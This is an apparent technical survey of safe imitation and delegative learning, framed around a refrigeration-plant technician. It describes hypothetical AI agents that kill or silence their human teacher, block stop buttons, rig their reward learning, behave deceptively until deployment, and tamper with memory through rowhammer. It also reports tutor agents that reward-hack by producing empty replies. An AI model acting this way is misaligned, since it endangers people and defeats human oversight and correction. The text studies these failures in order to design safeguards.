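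If the technician has never chosen an action, the program has no past situation to compare with, so it always asks her. If she has never opened the relief valve, she is safe from the program opening it, even if every policy it considers is false. The imitator's protection depended on having her true policy in its top set. But if she once opened the valve when the control room was empty, her safety depends on the program's similarity measure treating an occupied room as very different from an empty one.

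The proof bounds the number of mistakes and the regret each one adds. If n measurements describe a situation, the program makes roughly T × rⁿ mistakes, ignoring constants and logarithms. Because it only acts near a past answer, each mistake adds at most L × r to the regret. With T = 1,000,000, n = 1 and r = 0.0001, the program makes about 100 mistakes that each add at most 0.0001 × L, so the total regret is at most about 0.01 × L. A smaller r reduces both the number of mistakes and the regret from each, but requires more queries.

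This argument fails if any departure from the teacher's choice is fatal. Plaut, Zhu and Russell show that the learner would then have to avoid every mistake, which is impossible in general even for a class with a finite VC dimension. Transfer between similar situations makes the problem solvable by keeping the harm from each mistake small.

In 2024, Plaut and colleagues left open whether a learner could also earn high reward in a world with irreversible actions and no restarts. They answered this in a 2025 paper, which the *Journal of Machine Learning Research* published in 2026. Their measure of regret compares the reward the learner earns along its own path with the reward the teacher would have earned along hers, so a learner that enters Hell gets no credit for behaving well there.

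They build the algorithm in stages, starting with any standard learner that receives the right answer at every step. They change it to ask at random and learn only from those answers, then add the check for unfamiliar situations. Finally, they prove that a learner with guaranteed protection against catastrophe in general also earns nearly as much as the teacher, without further changes to the algorithm. The learner never sees payoffs, so its behaviour can't depend on them, and the same run satisfies the bound for every payoff that obeys local generalization. Plaut and colleagues can therefore choose payoffs that represent the probabilities of moving between states and use the bound to prove a limit on how far the learner's path departs from the teacher's.

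The table shows the leading terms of both papers' bounds for a million steps, leaving out constants and logarithms.

| Measurements per situation (n) | Catastrophe regret, 2024 | Share of steps with a query, 2024 | Catastrophe regret, 2025 | Share of steps with a query, 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.01 | 10% | 0.03 | 3% |
| 3 | 0.14 | 37% | 0.18 | 18% |
| 10 | 0.52 | 72% | 0.53 | 53% |

Even with n = 10, the 2025 bound on how often the learner asks for help falls to 1% of steps only after about 10⁴⁴ steps, and a real plant has far more than ten gauges. Plaut and colleagues note that this dependence on n is typical for learning from similarity, and that Kosoy avoids it by assuming a finite number of states. They also write that her regret bound grows linearly with the number of states, but her theorem uses the number of hypotheses and doesn't directly include the number of states. Kosoy's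 learner also approaches the best possible reward, while the learner of Plaut and colleagues is only guaranteed to come close to the teacher's reward.

### Can the learner remove the helper?

In Kosoy's 2019 theorem, the teacher has a policy in every state, including those in which she is dead, and must be ε-sane in all of them. The count of delegations depends on this, because it assumes that each of her answers carries information. Suppose the program kills the technician, the compressors keep running, and every hypothesis predicts that a dead technician returns the null action. Any useful action then has zero probability, so the program delegates. It receives null, learns nothing, and keeps delegating forever.

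The theorem covers the teacher's death if the reward is zero forever afterwards. All actions are then equally good, so even a dead teacher who returns null is ε-sane.

Plaut and colleagues also fix the teacher's policy at the start, and she "simply reports" its action whenever the learner asks. Both halves of the proof use her answers. The random queries limit the number of mistakes, and in unfamiliar situations the learner takes her action instead of guessing. But we can include her removal in the product of payoffs by counting it as the catastrophe, so that each payoff is the probability that she survives the step and can still answer. Whatever happens after a catastrophe doesn't affect the product, and every answer before it comes from a living teacher. Plaut and colleagues don't apply their theorem in this way, but since the bound covers all admissible payoffs, the learner would not need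 to know that her death is the event to avoid. However, her survival would have to obey local generalization, and the bound would only compare the learner's risk with the risk she runs herself.

If the technician dies of a stroke, the proof no longer applies to what happens next. A night without a technician is probably unlike any earlier night, so the program rings the bell. If the bell returns null, the program records null as her choice and copies it on similar nights.

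Kosoy's work on corruption relaxes the assumption more directly. In her 2017 paper on inverse reinforcement learning, corruption can mean that the channel is sabotaged, the teacher is manipulated or someone else takes the teacher's place. The theorem assumes that the teacher avoids corruption as if the program would behave in the worst possible way afterward. Kosoy considered this assumption much too strong, partly because the program might already have learned enough to continue safely without the teacher.

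*Improved formalism for corruption in DIRL* (2017) allows a corrupted teacher's choices to be arbitrary, but only if corrupting her requires an earlier action that she would never take. Corruption can also make her only slightly worse. She may then have some chance of taking the actions that lead to it, but that chance must be low enough to offset all the later errors.

*Delegative Reinforcement Learning with a Merely Sane Advisor* (2017) extends this to a learner that sees its own reward, and allows corruption to make the reward unreliable too. The technician has to be sane only in uncorrupted states, and she must never take an action that leads out of them. Kosoy replaces every corrupted state in each hypothesis with a zero-reward state that the program can't leave, much like the pessimistic agent's ruin model. The program then plans as if it would earn nothing after killing the technician,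 even if it would actually earn a full reward.

The proof appears to discard only states that the program can't reach from its starting state, so a fatal valve that it can reach stays in the model. A commenter on that post thought this step limited the result to worlds where every state is reachable from every other, but it doesn't seem to.

Here the learner's own action can remove the helper, and the theorem still gives a regret bound. It requires each hypothesis to specify the states in which the technician can no longer give true answers, and it requires the technician to have no chance of causing such a state herself. Kosoy called this requirement unrealistic for humans, because it assumes that the teacher can already avoid every catastrophe. A technician who might faint at the panel on any night doesn't meet it. Kosoy later extended the setting to teachers with a small probability of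 losing long-term value or becoming corrupted while they act.

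## Can the learner be built so that removing the teacher gains it nothing?

Kosoy's theorem about corruption requires that the technician never cause her own removal, which is a heavy demand. Engineers can also change how the program treats silence, when it may begin to act, how many people teach it, and what it tries to learn.

### An unanswered bell

The easiest change is to the log. When nobody answers the bell, the program records "no answer", leaves its posterior unchanged and takes the null action. If a colleague takes over in the morning, the program still has everything it learned from the technician.

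This would also give a hostile hypothesis that foresaw the outcome less reason to predict the fatal action. In Holtman's counterexample, counting null answers as the teacher's could leave a single hostile hypothesis in control of the plant. If the program records silence instead, the rival hypotheses keep disagreeing and the program mostly does nothing.

Holtman (2021), in *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems*, gives a planning agent a similar fallback. A stop button, a time limit or a limit on its expected score can halt the agent, which then takes the null action forever or follows a prepared shutdown policy. The time limit is there in case the human overseers are incapacitated. Holtman's limit runs from when the agent starts, but an engineer at the plant could set it to twelve hours and restart the count whenever the technician signs in. The program would then run for at most twelve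 hours after her death.

The fallback works only where stopping is safe. If null means leaving every setting alone, an open relief valve stays open. If it means switching off the compressors, the ammonia warms and the pressure rises. A prepared shutdown policy could close the valve and call the fire brigade, but someone has to write it in advance for every state in which the teacher might die.

The fallback can also give a planner conflicting incentives. Suppose the program earns 1 per night, has 100 nights left and stops earning if she falls silent. It would lose 100 by killing her, so it has a good reason to keep her alive. But it would also lose 100 if she pressed her stop button, so it has an equally good reason to keep her away from the button, perhaps by locking her in the control room. Holtman removes the second reason by having the agent plan as though the interlocks didn't exist.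 This also removes the first reason, because the agent no longer expects to lose anything if she falls silent.

In the discussion under *Formal Solution to the Inner Alignment Problem*, Christiano asked whether a system can safely wait and defer, or whether all the well-behaved systems might block at the same moment. Suppose 200 plants run copies of the program and share one duty engineer, who needs a minute per answer. If each plant's bell rings about once every 1,000 minutes, independently of the others, she gets a call every five minutes on average. But a heatwave could set off all the bells at once. If each plant needs an answer within ten minutes, she can reach only ten in time, and the other 190 do nothing while they wait.

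Kosoy replied that people could delegate this problem to an AI. They would start with a single AI project that researches how to organise the world, instead of trying to control trillions of robots. This avoids having to block many systems at once only because there is just one system, so it doesn't help an owner who already has 200 plants.

### Demonstrations before action

The program can also watch the technician make the first N choices before it acts. It can't harm her during that time, and her choices shift the weights of its hypotheses.

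How much weight the true hypothesis gains depends on how soon its rivals' predictions differ from its own. If half the hypotheses confidently predict one action and half predict another, Cohen and colleagues expect a single demonstration to nearly double the truth's weight. In their contrasting case, many hypotheses of similar weight each differ from the truth at only one step, so each demonstration eliminates only one hypothesis. The table applies both patterns to Holtman's 10¹⁰ equally weighted hypotheses and adds his case, where all the rivals match the truth until later.

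| When the rivals disagree with the truth | Weight of the truth after 20 demonstrations | After a million demonstrations |
|---|---|---|
| Half of those remaining at each step | 10⁻⁴ | 1 |
| One at each step | 10⁻¹⁰ | 1.0001 × 10⁻¹⁰ |
| None until later | 10⁻¹⁰ | 10⁻¹⁰ |

In the first row, about 34 demonstrations are enough to leave only the truth. Raising w would also tighten the imitator's guarantees. If engineers set α in proportion to w, the limits on the imitator's queries and errors grow with the fourth power of 1/w, so each doubling of w divides them by about 16, and ten doublings divide them by about a trillion.

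Increasing N doesn't improve the third row, and a hostile hypothesis doesn't have to depend on N. The log records who chose each action, so a hypothesis can predict the technician perfectly until the first entry marked as the program's own. Every initial demonstration comes before that entry, so none of them can rule out such a hypothesis.

An engineer who assumes that the technician ignores these marks could exclude every hypothesis that uses them. But a hypothesis can use the date instead. Demonstrations that end in February cannot rule out "Open the valve on the first alarm after 1 March." To guard against such a hypothesis, the engineer still depends on α being low enough to keep the truth in the top set.

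### Several teachers

A second technician could answer the bell if the first one died. Suppose each of k technicians has an independent 1% chance of becoming unavailable during a year, and nobody replaces them before the year ends. The chance of losing them all is 0.01ᵏ. Now add a shared cause, such as a gas leak in the one control room they all use, with a probability of 0.1% a year. The chance becomes

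0.001 + 0.999 × 0.01ᵏ

| Technicians | Independent losses only | With the shared cause |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 in 100 | 1 in 91 |
| 2 | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 909 |
| 3 | 1 in a million | 1 in 999 |
| 5 | 1 in 10 billion | 1 in 1,000 |

If a shared cause can kill all the technicians, adding a third helps very little, and the owner would do better to put the second one in another building. The program itself may be a shared cause, since it could kill all five technicians by opening the relief valve while they are in the control room. Holtman recommends giving powerful agents several redundant safeguards and layers of oversight that are unlikely to all fail at once. He also says that no technique can provably eliminate the risk.

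Several teachers can also disagree, and a program that pursues reward may then benefit from losing some of them. Suppose a plan goes ahead if most of the technicians who answer say yes, and two of the three would say no. The program could get its plan approved by removing those two. Requiring two yes votes from the three appointed technicians prevents this, since a dead technician can't vote yes. The drawback is that nothing gets approved on a night when two of them are ill. And if the owner replaces a dead technician with someone more likely to agree, the program again benefits from removing technicians who would say no.

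The program may not have to remove any teacher if it can choose which one to ask. *Pitfalls of learning a reward function online* (Armstrong, Leike and colleagues, 2020) illustrates this with a child who asks a parent for career advice and adopts whatever goal the parent names. Being a banker is worth 10 and being a doctor is worth 1, because a banker's rewards are easier to get. If the mother always says "banker" and the father always says "doctor", the child chooses its own goal by choosing a parent. It would still ask the mother if doing so reduced its reward by 1 under either goal, because the remaining 9 is more than the 1 it would get by asking the father.

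### When can a learner steer what it learns?

Armstrong and colleagues define two conditions for a learner that discovers its reward function while acting on it. The stronger condition is that the learning process is *uninfluenceable*. This means that there are fixed probabilities P(R | μ), one for each reward function R and environment μ, such that after any complete history

P(R | history) = the sum, over all environments μ, of P(R | μ) × P(μ | history)

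The learner's actions appear only in the history. They can help it find out which environment it is in, but they can't change which reward function is right in that environment, so learning the goal is like learning any other fact.

The weaker condition is that the process is *unriggable*, which means that from any point in a history, the learner expects to end up with the same average reward function whatever policy it follows. Every uninfluenceable process is unriggable. The converse holds in a limited sense. If we describe the possible environments in enough detail, then for every unriggable process there is an uninfluenceable one with the same average reward functions.

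The parents meet different conditions depending on what the child believes about them:

- If they certainly agree, but the child doesn't know on which career, the process is uninfluenceable, and either parent will reveal the same fact.
- If each parent is equally likely to say either career, independently of the other, the process is unriggable but not uninfluenceable. The odds are even whomever the child asks, but when the parents disagree, its choice settles the goal.
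- If the mother certainly says "banker" and the father "doctor", the process is riggable.

An unriggable learning process can still be manipulated. In another example, a coin toss decides whether a chess program plays white or black, and the program normally gets a reward if its own side wins. Before the toss, it can swap the rewards so that it gets one if the other side wins instead. White and black remain equally likely to be the colour whose win is rewarded, so the process is unriggable. But after a swap the program is rewarded for losing, which is much easier than winning.

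Armstrong and colleagues tested such learners on a small grid containing the two parents, a pile of money for the banker and a stethoscope for the doctor. Each move carries a penalty of 0.1. The standard learner gives each career a probability of one half until it meets a parent, then adopts that parent's answer. The counterfactual learner adopts the goal it would have learned by walking straight to the mother, so it in effect treats her answer as correct. The scores also use her answer, so the test's design favours the counterfactual learner.

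| What the parents would say | Standard learner | Its score | Counterfactual learner's score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mother "banker", father "doctor" | Asks the mother, although it knows her answer, then takes the money | 9.5 | 9.9 |
| Both "doctor" | Asks nobody and takes the money | −0.1 | 0.9 |
| All four combinations equally likely | Asks the father, who is nearer | 2.45 | 5.0 |

The second row is the closest to removing a teacher. The standard learner predicts with certainty that both parents would say "doctor", but until it hears the answer it can count the money as half a success, for a total of 4.9 by its own count. If a parent were about to tell it, its best total would fall to 0.9, so it would gain up to 4 points by stopping the parent from speaking. The grid has no action for silencing a teacher, but a plant with a relief valve does.

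### What she would have said

The counterfactual learner comes from a general method for making any learning process uninfluenceable. Armstrong and colleagues explain the method with an envelope. A program told to pursue the goal that somebody wrote in the envelope an hour ago can't change that goal. If the goal is whatever the envelope will contain in an hour, the program can write its own. But if the goal is what the envelope *would have contained* in an hour had nobody switched the program on, the program can't change it by writing in the envelope.

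We choose a default policy, such as doing nothing. For each possible environment μ, we work out which histories that policy would produce and which reward functions the original process would learn from them. The resulting probabilities are the fixed P(R | μ) in the definition.

Suppose the technician types the night's goal into her terminal every evening. She enters "keep the food as cold as possible" nine evenings in ten and "save electricity" on the other. The program scores 10 for saving electricity if that is the goal, 1 for keeping the food as cold as possible if that is the goal, and 0 for pursuing the wrong one. It could also kill her before she types and enter "save electricity" itself, though the effort would take 0.5 off its score.

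If it waits for her entry, it can expect 0.1 × 10 + 0.9 × 1 = 1.9 under either target. If it kills her, the results differ:

| | Goal is whatever the terminal shows | Goal is what she would have entered had the program done nothing |
|---|---|---|
| Wait for her entry | 1.9 | 1.9 |
| Kill her and enter "save electricity" | 10 − 0.5 = 9.5 | 0.1 × 10 − 0.5 = 0.5 |

Under the ordinary target, the program gains 7.6 by killing her. Under the counterfactual target, it loses 1.4, because her death doesn't change what she would have entered and the program now has to guess what that was. Its best guess is saving electricity, since keeping the food coldest would bring only 0.9 on average.

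Most of that loss comes from losing information. If the program already knew that she would enter "coldest", it would expect 1 from waiting and 0.5 from killing her, so the effort of killing her would be the only reason not to do it. The counterfactual target removes the gain from corrupting her answer, but it doesn't make her valuable once the program can predict the answer.

The target also requires a causal model in which her opinion normally causes the entry, the program's own typing can cause one too, and an entry the program typed is no evidence of her opinion. If the model omits the second cause, the program treats its own "save electricity" as proof of what she wanted and again calculates an expected 9.5. This is the self-delusion that Ortega and colleagues described, and the counterfactual wording doesn't prevent it.

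Armstrong and colleagues assume that the agent knows the causal graph and the relevant probabilities. Learning these safely from the log would be hard, because if the program has never typed at her terminal, no past entry shows what would happen if it did. Holtman notes that a lookup table of past states can fit all the data without using the agent's actions. He expects a preference for short models, especially combined with random exploration, to exclude such tables in most cases, but in the plant a random action might kill her.

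Somebody must also define what counts as "the technician" and "entering a goal", so that an intruder at her keyboard doesn't qualify. Armstrong and colleagues warn that a learning process will almost certainly be riggable if people can modify it while it runs. The engineers therefore have to get most of the details right before they switch the program on, even though the design is meant to let a human correct mistakes as they appear.

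The counterfactual question also becomes harder to answer over time. After a year of the program's decisions, the plant may have new equipment and different stock. What she would have wanted if the program had never run the plant may give little guidance for running it as it is now.

### Planning in a false world

Holtman's method, counterfactual planning, lets people keep changing the agent's goal. At each step, the agent uses what it has learned to build a model of the future, and the designer deliberately makes that model wrong in one respect. The agent finds the best action in this false world and takes the same action in the real one. Holtman calls the false world the planning world and the real one the learning world.

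In his example, people give the agent its reward function through an input terminal. The current function counts paperclips. One action makes 10 paperclips, and another enters a new function that gives a reward of 10¹⁰⁰⁰⁰ per step. An agent with an accurate planning world takes over the terminal and has a strong incentive to remove anyone in its way. The reward is so large that the agent would start a fight even with a 1% chance of winning.

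Holtman's safer agent plans as if the current function will score every future step, whatever anyone enters later. Under that assumption, taking over the terminal would waste a step that could have produced 10 clips. In reality the terminal still works, and if someone enters a new function, the agent uses it from the next step. The agent needs to know only what the terminal shows now, not what its teacher would have said, so a false entry from an intruder takes effect as readily as a true one.

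Holtman calls this agent *indifferent* to the future signal from the terminal, meaning that no value of the signal would change its expected score in the planning world. The indifference covers only the signal, so the agent might still take the terminal itself apart for spare parts or scrap metal. To discourage this, Holtman suggests putting the terminal far from the factory and supplying cheaper scrap nearby.

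The technician is in the same position. Suppose the current goal is to save electricity and heating the control room takes 5 kilowatt-hours a night. A program that is perfectly indifferent to everything she might type still saves 5 kilowatt-hours a night if she is dead and the heating is off. Such a small gain wouldn't trigger Holtman's limit on the expected score, which works best against large gains. In the terminal example, a limit of 3 would stop the program as soon as it found the plan worth 9.5, before it took the first step.

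People's behaviour in the planning world can also cause trouble. The agent may find that it could make more paperclips by threatening everyone, and that the threat works better if it first blocks the stop button. In simulations that Holtman describes, people in the planning world attack the agent because their terminal has no effect. An agent that expects such an attack has a reason to prepare for it, even though the real technician could have typed a correction.

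Holtman proposes protecting the agent's own hardware with a safety zone, and an engineer could try the same for the control room. The designer first caps the reward for each step, so that no plan can gain more than some total B. Sensors report any intrusion into the zone, and each report subtracts 200 × B from the agent's reward. A plan with a 99% chance of going undetected has an expected penalty of 2B, which is more than it could gain. To protect the technician, the sensors could measure ammonia in the air she breathes. The agent would then expect a net loss from any plan with more than a 0.5% chance of setting them off.

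This still depends on the agent's model predicting the sensors correctly. Very high penalties can also lead the agent to build defences around the zone, which Holtman thinks might endanger bystanders. If the agent builds a second program to help it, that program probably won't have any of these safeguards, because they don't help earn the reward. Holtman says the general problem of stopping such programs is unsolved.

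### Side effects and who performs the action

All these designs leave open two problems that Kosoy raised in the 2021 discussion. One is that a hypothesis can do harm just by running on a computer. Demski explains her terms for this in *Formal Inner Alignment, Prospectus*. A *Cartesian daemon* is a hostile hypothesis that keeps to the system's intended inputs and outputs, and a non-Cartesian one goes outside them. One of his examples is a rowhammer attack, in which a program accesses the same row of computer memory so often that bits flip in neighbouring rows. A hypothesis could use this to change its own weight or the log without making a wrong prediction. Silence, demonstrations and extra teachers can't reveal the attack, because they only affect how the program responds to predictions and answers.

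The best answer Kosoy knows is homomorphic encryption, which lets a computer calculate with encrypted data without decrypting it. A hypothesis run this way could not easily control what physically happens in the machine, because it wouldn't have the key. But such calculations are far slower than ordinary ones, and the program may have to run billions of hypotheses.

*Side-channels* argues that designers can at least keep an attacker inside a computation from learning about the outside world. They would have to remove its access to clocks, networks and randomness, use error-correcting memory, and train it only on data that would be just as likely in a very different universe. The last condition rules out most imitators, because their training data, such as a log of one technician's choices in an ammonia plant, contains many facts about this universe.

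Kosoy's other problem is that the technician and the program may carry out the same action in physically different ways. Suppose the technician always walks through the compressor room before she restarts a machine, to check that nobody is repairing it, but the log records only "restart". The program correctly learns that she restarts a stopped machine nine times in ten. It then restarts machines at the same rate from the control system, without checking the room, and could injure a colleague who is repairing one.

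The inequality for single actions holds throughout, but it gives no protection here because the technician restarted machines all the time. Demonstrations made the program more confident, and a second technician who also checks the room would have added nothing. The counterfactual target also fails, since the first technician would have chosen to restart most stopped machines.

An engineer could reduce the difference by making the technician use the same control system as the program and by adding footage from a camera in the compressor room to the log. But each addition covers only something the engineer has noticed. If the technician also listens for voices before she presses the button, and nobody has thought to install a microphone, the log still leaves out part of what made her restarts safe.

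## How much of this holds for trained neural networks?

The imitator's guarantees require it to keep a list of hypotheses, update a weight on each one and consult every plausible hypothesis before each action. Engineers rarely train neural networks this way. They usually adjust a single network's parameters in small steps to reduce its errors on the training data, a procedure called stochastic gradient descent (SGD), and then deploy the final version. A plant run by such a network would have one prediction of the technician's next move and no others to compare it with.

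In the discussion under *Formal Solution to the Inner Alignment Problem*, Hubinger compared SGD to picking the single most probable hypothesis under a prior that favours simple ones. In the earlier example of the high-pressure alarm, such a learner opened the relief valve with probability 0.8. Hubinger expects engineers to use local search anyway, because it uses computing power more efficiently than tracking many candidates. But local search stops at whichever well-performing model is easiest to find, and if that model is hostile, the existence of an honest one elsewhere in the search space doesn't help.

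Cohen replied that an intelligent predictor has to consider several explanations, as people do when a speaker's meaning is unclear. He expected any search capable of this to find every model a human could think of. Hubinger disagreed, because evolution produced intelligent predictors though evolution isn't one itself. SGD might likewise produce one network that compares hypotheses internally. But the engineers couldn't then apply the imitator's rule, because they would see only the network's final answer and not the probabilities it had compared.

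### Recovering several hypotheses

Kosoy suggested several ways to get more than one hypothesis out of deep learning. Engineers could train many networks from different random starting points, or add noise to the training, and check how well the resulting networks agree. They could estimate confidence with a neural network Gaussian process, a mathematical description of very wide networks that gives an uncertainty with each prediction. Or, for each prediction, they could train a second network to make the opposite prediction and see whether the second network takes longer to train or needs larger weights.

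Her most detailed proposal is to train a network to recognise when it should ask. The network practises on a large number of artificial worlds, where the engineers know the true probability qᵢ of each outcome i. It can ask for help, for a reward of 0, or predict probabilities pᵢ, for a reward of

1 − (1 − δ) × the largest value, over all outcomes i, of (pᵢ + ε)/(qᵢ + ε)

Here δ and ε are small constants. Suppose they are 0.1 and 0.01, and the technician in an artificial plant never opens the valve. A perfect prediction earns 0.1. A network that assigns a probability of 0.05 to opening the valve gets a ratio of 0.06/0.01 = 6 and a reward of −4.4, so it would have done better to ask. The formula penalizes overestimates much more than underestimates. Kosoy said this version was probably not quite right.

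Hubinger objected that training on a reward doesn't guarantee a network that pursues it. A deceptive network could behave well until it detected evidence that training was over, such as a date or news that someone had factored a famous large number. Kosoy answered that her artificial worlds contain no such evidence. If the real world is like a random draw from the same collection, the network can't distinguish it from training. Testing the network in n worlds, each for as long as it will later run, then reduces the chance of failure to about 1/n. By that estimate, reducing the risk to the technician to one in a billion would take about a billion simulated careers, which Kosoy herself called prohibitive. Hubinger doubted that a network trained only on artificial worlds could compete with one trained on real text. He accepted that the argument depended on realizability, but seriously questioned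 whether realizability would hold in practice.

### Networks that err together

Training many networks helps only if they make different mistakes. Hubinger said in 2021 that networks trained by the same process probably behave very similarly, and that the differences shrink as networks grow. Another commenter worried that all the networks in an ensemble (a group consulted together) might share the same oddities, with none resembling the true teacher. Cohen agreed that this could happen.

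In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) later compared language models' answers to thousands of multiple-choice questions. When two of the 71 models on one leaderboard both got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer about 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had picked wrong answers at random. More accurate models shared more of their errors, even when they came from different companies and had different designs.

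Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, studied language models that judge which of two responses is better. If n judges have an average error correlation of ρ, their votes carry about as much statistical information as

n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

independent judges. The table gives results for the same 400 pairs of responses.

| Judges | Number | Error correlation | Equivalent independent judges |
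|---|---|---|---|
| Five small open models, each with two prompts | 10 | 0.18 | 3.75 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 | 3 | 0.56 | 1.41 |
| Those three and three Gemini models | 6 | 0.44 | 1.88 |
| All six, plus the five small models with one prompt each | 11 | 0.19 | 3.83 |

The closest test of an ensemble in Kosoy's sense used two judges that differed only in their random training seed. Their errors correlated at 0.36 to 0.39, and adding the second to a bank of judges increased the bank's effective size by only 0.11. According to the formula, if every pair had a correlation of 0.375, even an unlimited number of seeds would be equivalent to fewer than 1/0.375 ≈ 2.7 independent judges. Mixing strong and weak models worked better than adding more strong ones.

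These figures describe averages and votes, but Cohen and colleagues' imitator asks the teacher for help if even one plausible hypothesis disagrees, so the danger is that all the hypotheses make the same mistake. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), a majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, less than the best single model's 90.5%. Yet at least one model was right on 98.4%. A learner that asked for help whenever the models disagreed would therefore have avoided nearly all the errors, though it would have asked very often.

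All 15 models were wrong on the remaining 1.6% of questions. If each model had been wrong a third of the time, independently of the others, all 15 would have failed on about one question in 14 million. When models failed, they chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average, so on some of the questions that all 15 got wrong, there may have been no disagreement to trigger a query.

Disagreement between networks can still be a better warning than one network's confidence. In *Reliability analysis for BraTS-GoAT segmentation* (2026), three networks that differed only in their seeds outlined tumours in brain scans. When the researchers corrupted the images, disagreement rose in cases where a single network's confidence didn't change. *Predictive Uncertainty for Neural CAE Surrogates* (2026) adds that disagreement reveals an unfamiliar input only if the networks respond to it differently,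 which engineers have to check by experiment. None of these tests included networks that erred on purpose, so we can't tell from them how often hostile networks would choose the same moment to err.

### A penalty for departing from the teacher

Developers usually train a base language model to predict human text, then use reinforcement learning to train it further to earn a reward. To keep the new model from exploiting flaws in the reward, they subtract a penalty for departing from the base model. This penalty is the KL divergence described earlier, averaged over the new model's outputs.

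If the base model were a trusted person, this would be a strong safeguard, because any action she would never take would carry an infinite penalty. *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* (Conference on Uncertainty in Artificial Intelligence, 2025) shows that the safeguard fails when the base model is only a Bayesian imitation of her.

One reason is that the KL divergence depends on its direction. Suppose the technician never opens the valve, and the imitator gives it a probability of 1 in 1,000. The divergence from the technician to the imitator is only 0.001. A program that copies the imitator exactly incurs no penalty, but the divergence from the program to the technician is infinite, because the program sometimes opens the valve and she never does. Training an imitator makes the divergence from the technician to the imitator small, but doesn't limit the divergence from the program to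 the technician.

The main theorem concerns new situations. It considers an event E that has never happened before, a goal U, and any value v below the best the agent could achieve. Let K stand for the length in bits of the shortest program that computes something. The theorem then implies that:

*When E first happens, there is a policy that achieves more than v from then on, and whose total divergence from the Bayesian imitator is less than K(U) + K(E) + K(v × ξ) + d bits.*

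Here ξ is the probability the imitator assigned to the history so far, and d is a small constant. The paper states a slightly looser bound, but its proof gives this one. The teacher's habits don't appear in the bound.

For each hypothesis about the technician, the proof uses a hostile one that makes the same predictions until E happens and then predicts actions that pursue U. The extra instructions take at most Δ bits, where Δ is the sum in the theorem, so the hostile hypothesis has at least 2^(−Δ) times the weight of the original. Observations before E can't change this ratio. When E happens, the imitator assigns at least that share of its probability to the reward-seeking policy, so an agent can follow the policy for a one-off penalty of at most Δ bits.

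Suppose E is "the log reaches its millionth entry" and Δ is 30 bits, or about 21 nats (a nat is about 1.44 bits). The engineers allow an average of 0.01 nats per decision over 10,000 decisions, or 100 nats in total. The agent can imitate the technician until the millionth entry, then use 21 of those nats to switch to pursuing reward for the rest of its life. If it gets the most reward by taking control of its own reward and getting rid of anyone who might interfere, the penalty won't stop it. The term K(v × ξ) could make Δ much larger, although the agent can choose a slightly lower, simpler v.

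More demonstrations hardly help, because they only rule out events that have already happened. Cohen, Hutter, Bengio and Russell prove that, as demonstrations accumulate, the complexity of the simplest event that hasn't happened yet grows more slowly than any computable function that goes to infinity. They compare this with self-driving cars, which keep meeting new road conditions despite enormous datasets. They also find that another common measure of difference, total variation distance, works worse. When it is used to limit how far the agent can depart from the base model, only the actions that are best for the flawed reward become more likely, even if the base model is a perfect copy of the teacher.

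Under the theorem, a harmful policy exists within the penalty, but training may not find it. To test whether it does, the researchers trained an agent to write a tutor's side of a conversation with a student, using Mixtral, an open language model, as the base model. Mixtral also wrote the student's replies. A smaller model scored how positive each reply was, from 0 to 1, and the score was the agent's reward. Each conversation lasted 256 tokens (words or parts of words).

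The researchers had trouble tuning an ordinary penalty, so they designed the agent to stay within a fixed KL budget per conversation. They trained three agents with a budget of 20 nats and four with 10 nats, but discarded one of the four because it had learned too little.

The agents with a budget of 20 nats learned to leave their replies empty. An empty reply from the student counts as neutral and earns a reward of 0.5, so an agent could collect that reward repeatedly by getting both sides to send empty replies. The agents used most of their budget on the first few, after which Mixtral itself predicted more empty replies. They also switched from double to single spacing to fit more replies into the conversation. With 10 nats, the agents produced these empty exchanges only some of the time. The researchers then had GPT-3.5 Turbo compare pairs of conversations.

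| Comparison | First one better | First one more complex or unpredictable |
|---|---|---|
| Base model and 10-nat agent | 84.7% | 71.0% |
| Base model and 20-nat agent | 88.7% | 96.0% |
| 10-nat agent and 20-nat agent | 82.3% | 85.7% |

With a budget of 10 nats, an agent can always do something that the base model does in only about one in 22,000 conversations (e¹⁰ ≈ 22,026). The researchers doubt that even one in 22,000 real tutors would keep answering a student with silence, so the agent had probably moved further from real people than from the model of them. Doubling the length of the conversations without raising the budget didn't make silence rarer, and with 20 nats it became more common. A low penalty per token can therefore be misleading, because most of the penalty comes from the switch to silence and very little from the tokens that follow.

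This evidence is modest because it comes from six agents, one base model and one crude reward, and the harm was a tutor's rudeness. Silence was simple for reasons other than being the best policy for the reward, so the experiment didn't test that step of the theory. It did show that an agent can steer an imitator into simple behaviour that the imitator's human examples would rarely show.

The proposed remedy replaces "Don't do anything I wouldn't do" with "Don't do anything I mightn't do". The base model would be Cohen and colleagues' conservative imitator, which never gives an action more probability than the teacher does while her true policy is in the top set. The agent's divergence from this imitator is then at least as large as its divergence from the teacher, so limiting the first also limits the second. If the teacher never opens the valve, the agent can't open it under any finite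 limit on divergence.

The agent would have to ask for help when no action fit its budget, and it could surpass humans only moderately. Nobody has tested the idea, because nobody knows how to compute the conservative imitator for a large model. An ensemble might approximate it, but *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* advises against relying on an ensemble where a catastrophe is possible, unless there is a strong argument that the ensemble covers all relevant hypotheses. The measurements of shared errors make that argument harder to make.

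### Learners that ask for help

Engineers have built many learners that ask for help but have no such guarantee. *When and What to Teach* (2026) traces them back to DAgger, which assumed unlimited access to the teacher. SafeDAgger (2016) asked only when it predicted that its choice would differ from the teacher's, and ThriftyDAgger (2022) kept interventions within a set limit. *Robot-Gated Interactive Imitation Learning with Adaptive Intervention Mechanism* (2025) found that a fixed uncertainty threshold adapts poorly as the robot improves, so its robot learns when to ask.

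Some recent robots need very little human help. *UniIntervene++* (2026) reports training on five real tasks that involved precise, forceful or flexible handling. People had to intervene at 0.77% of steps, compared with 54.03% for an earlier method, HIL-SERL, and the robots succeeded in 89.67% of trials. But a helper was still in control at 56% of steps, nearly always a second trained program that can make its own mistakes. In *AutoIntervene* (2026), two rounds of targeted human help raised the average success rate on seven tasks by 49.1 percentage points.

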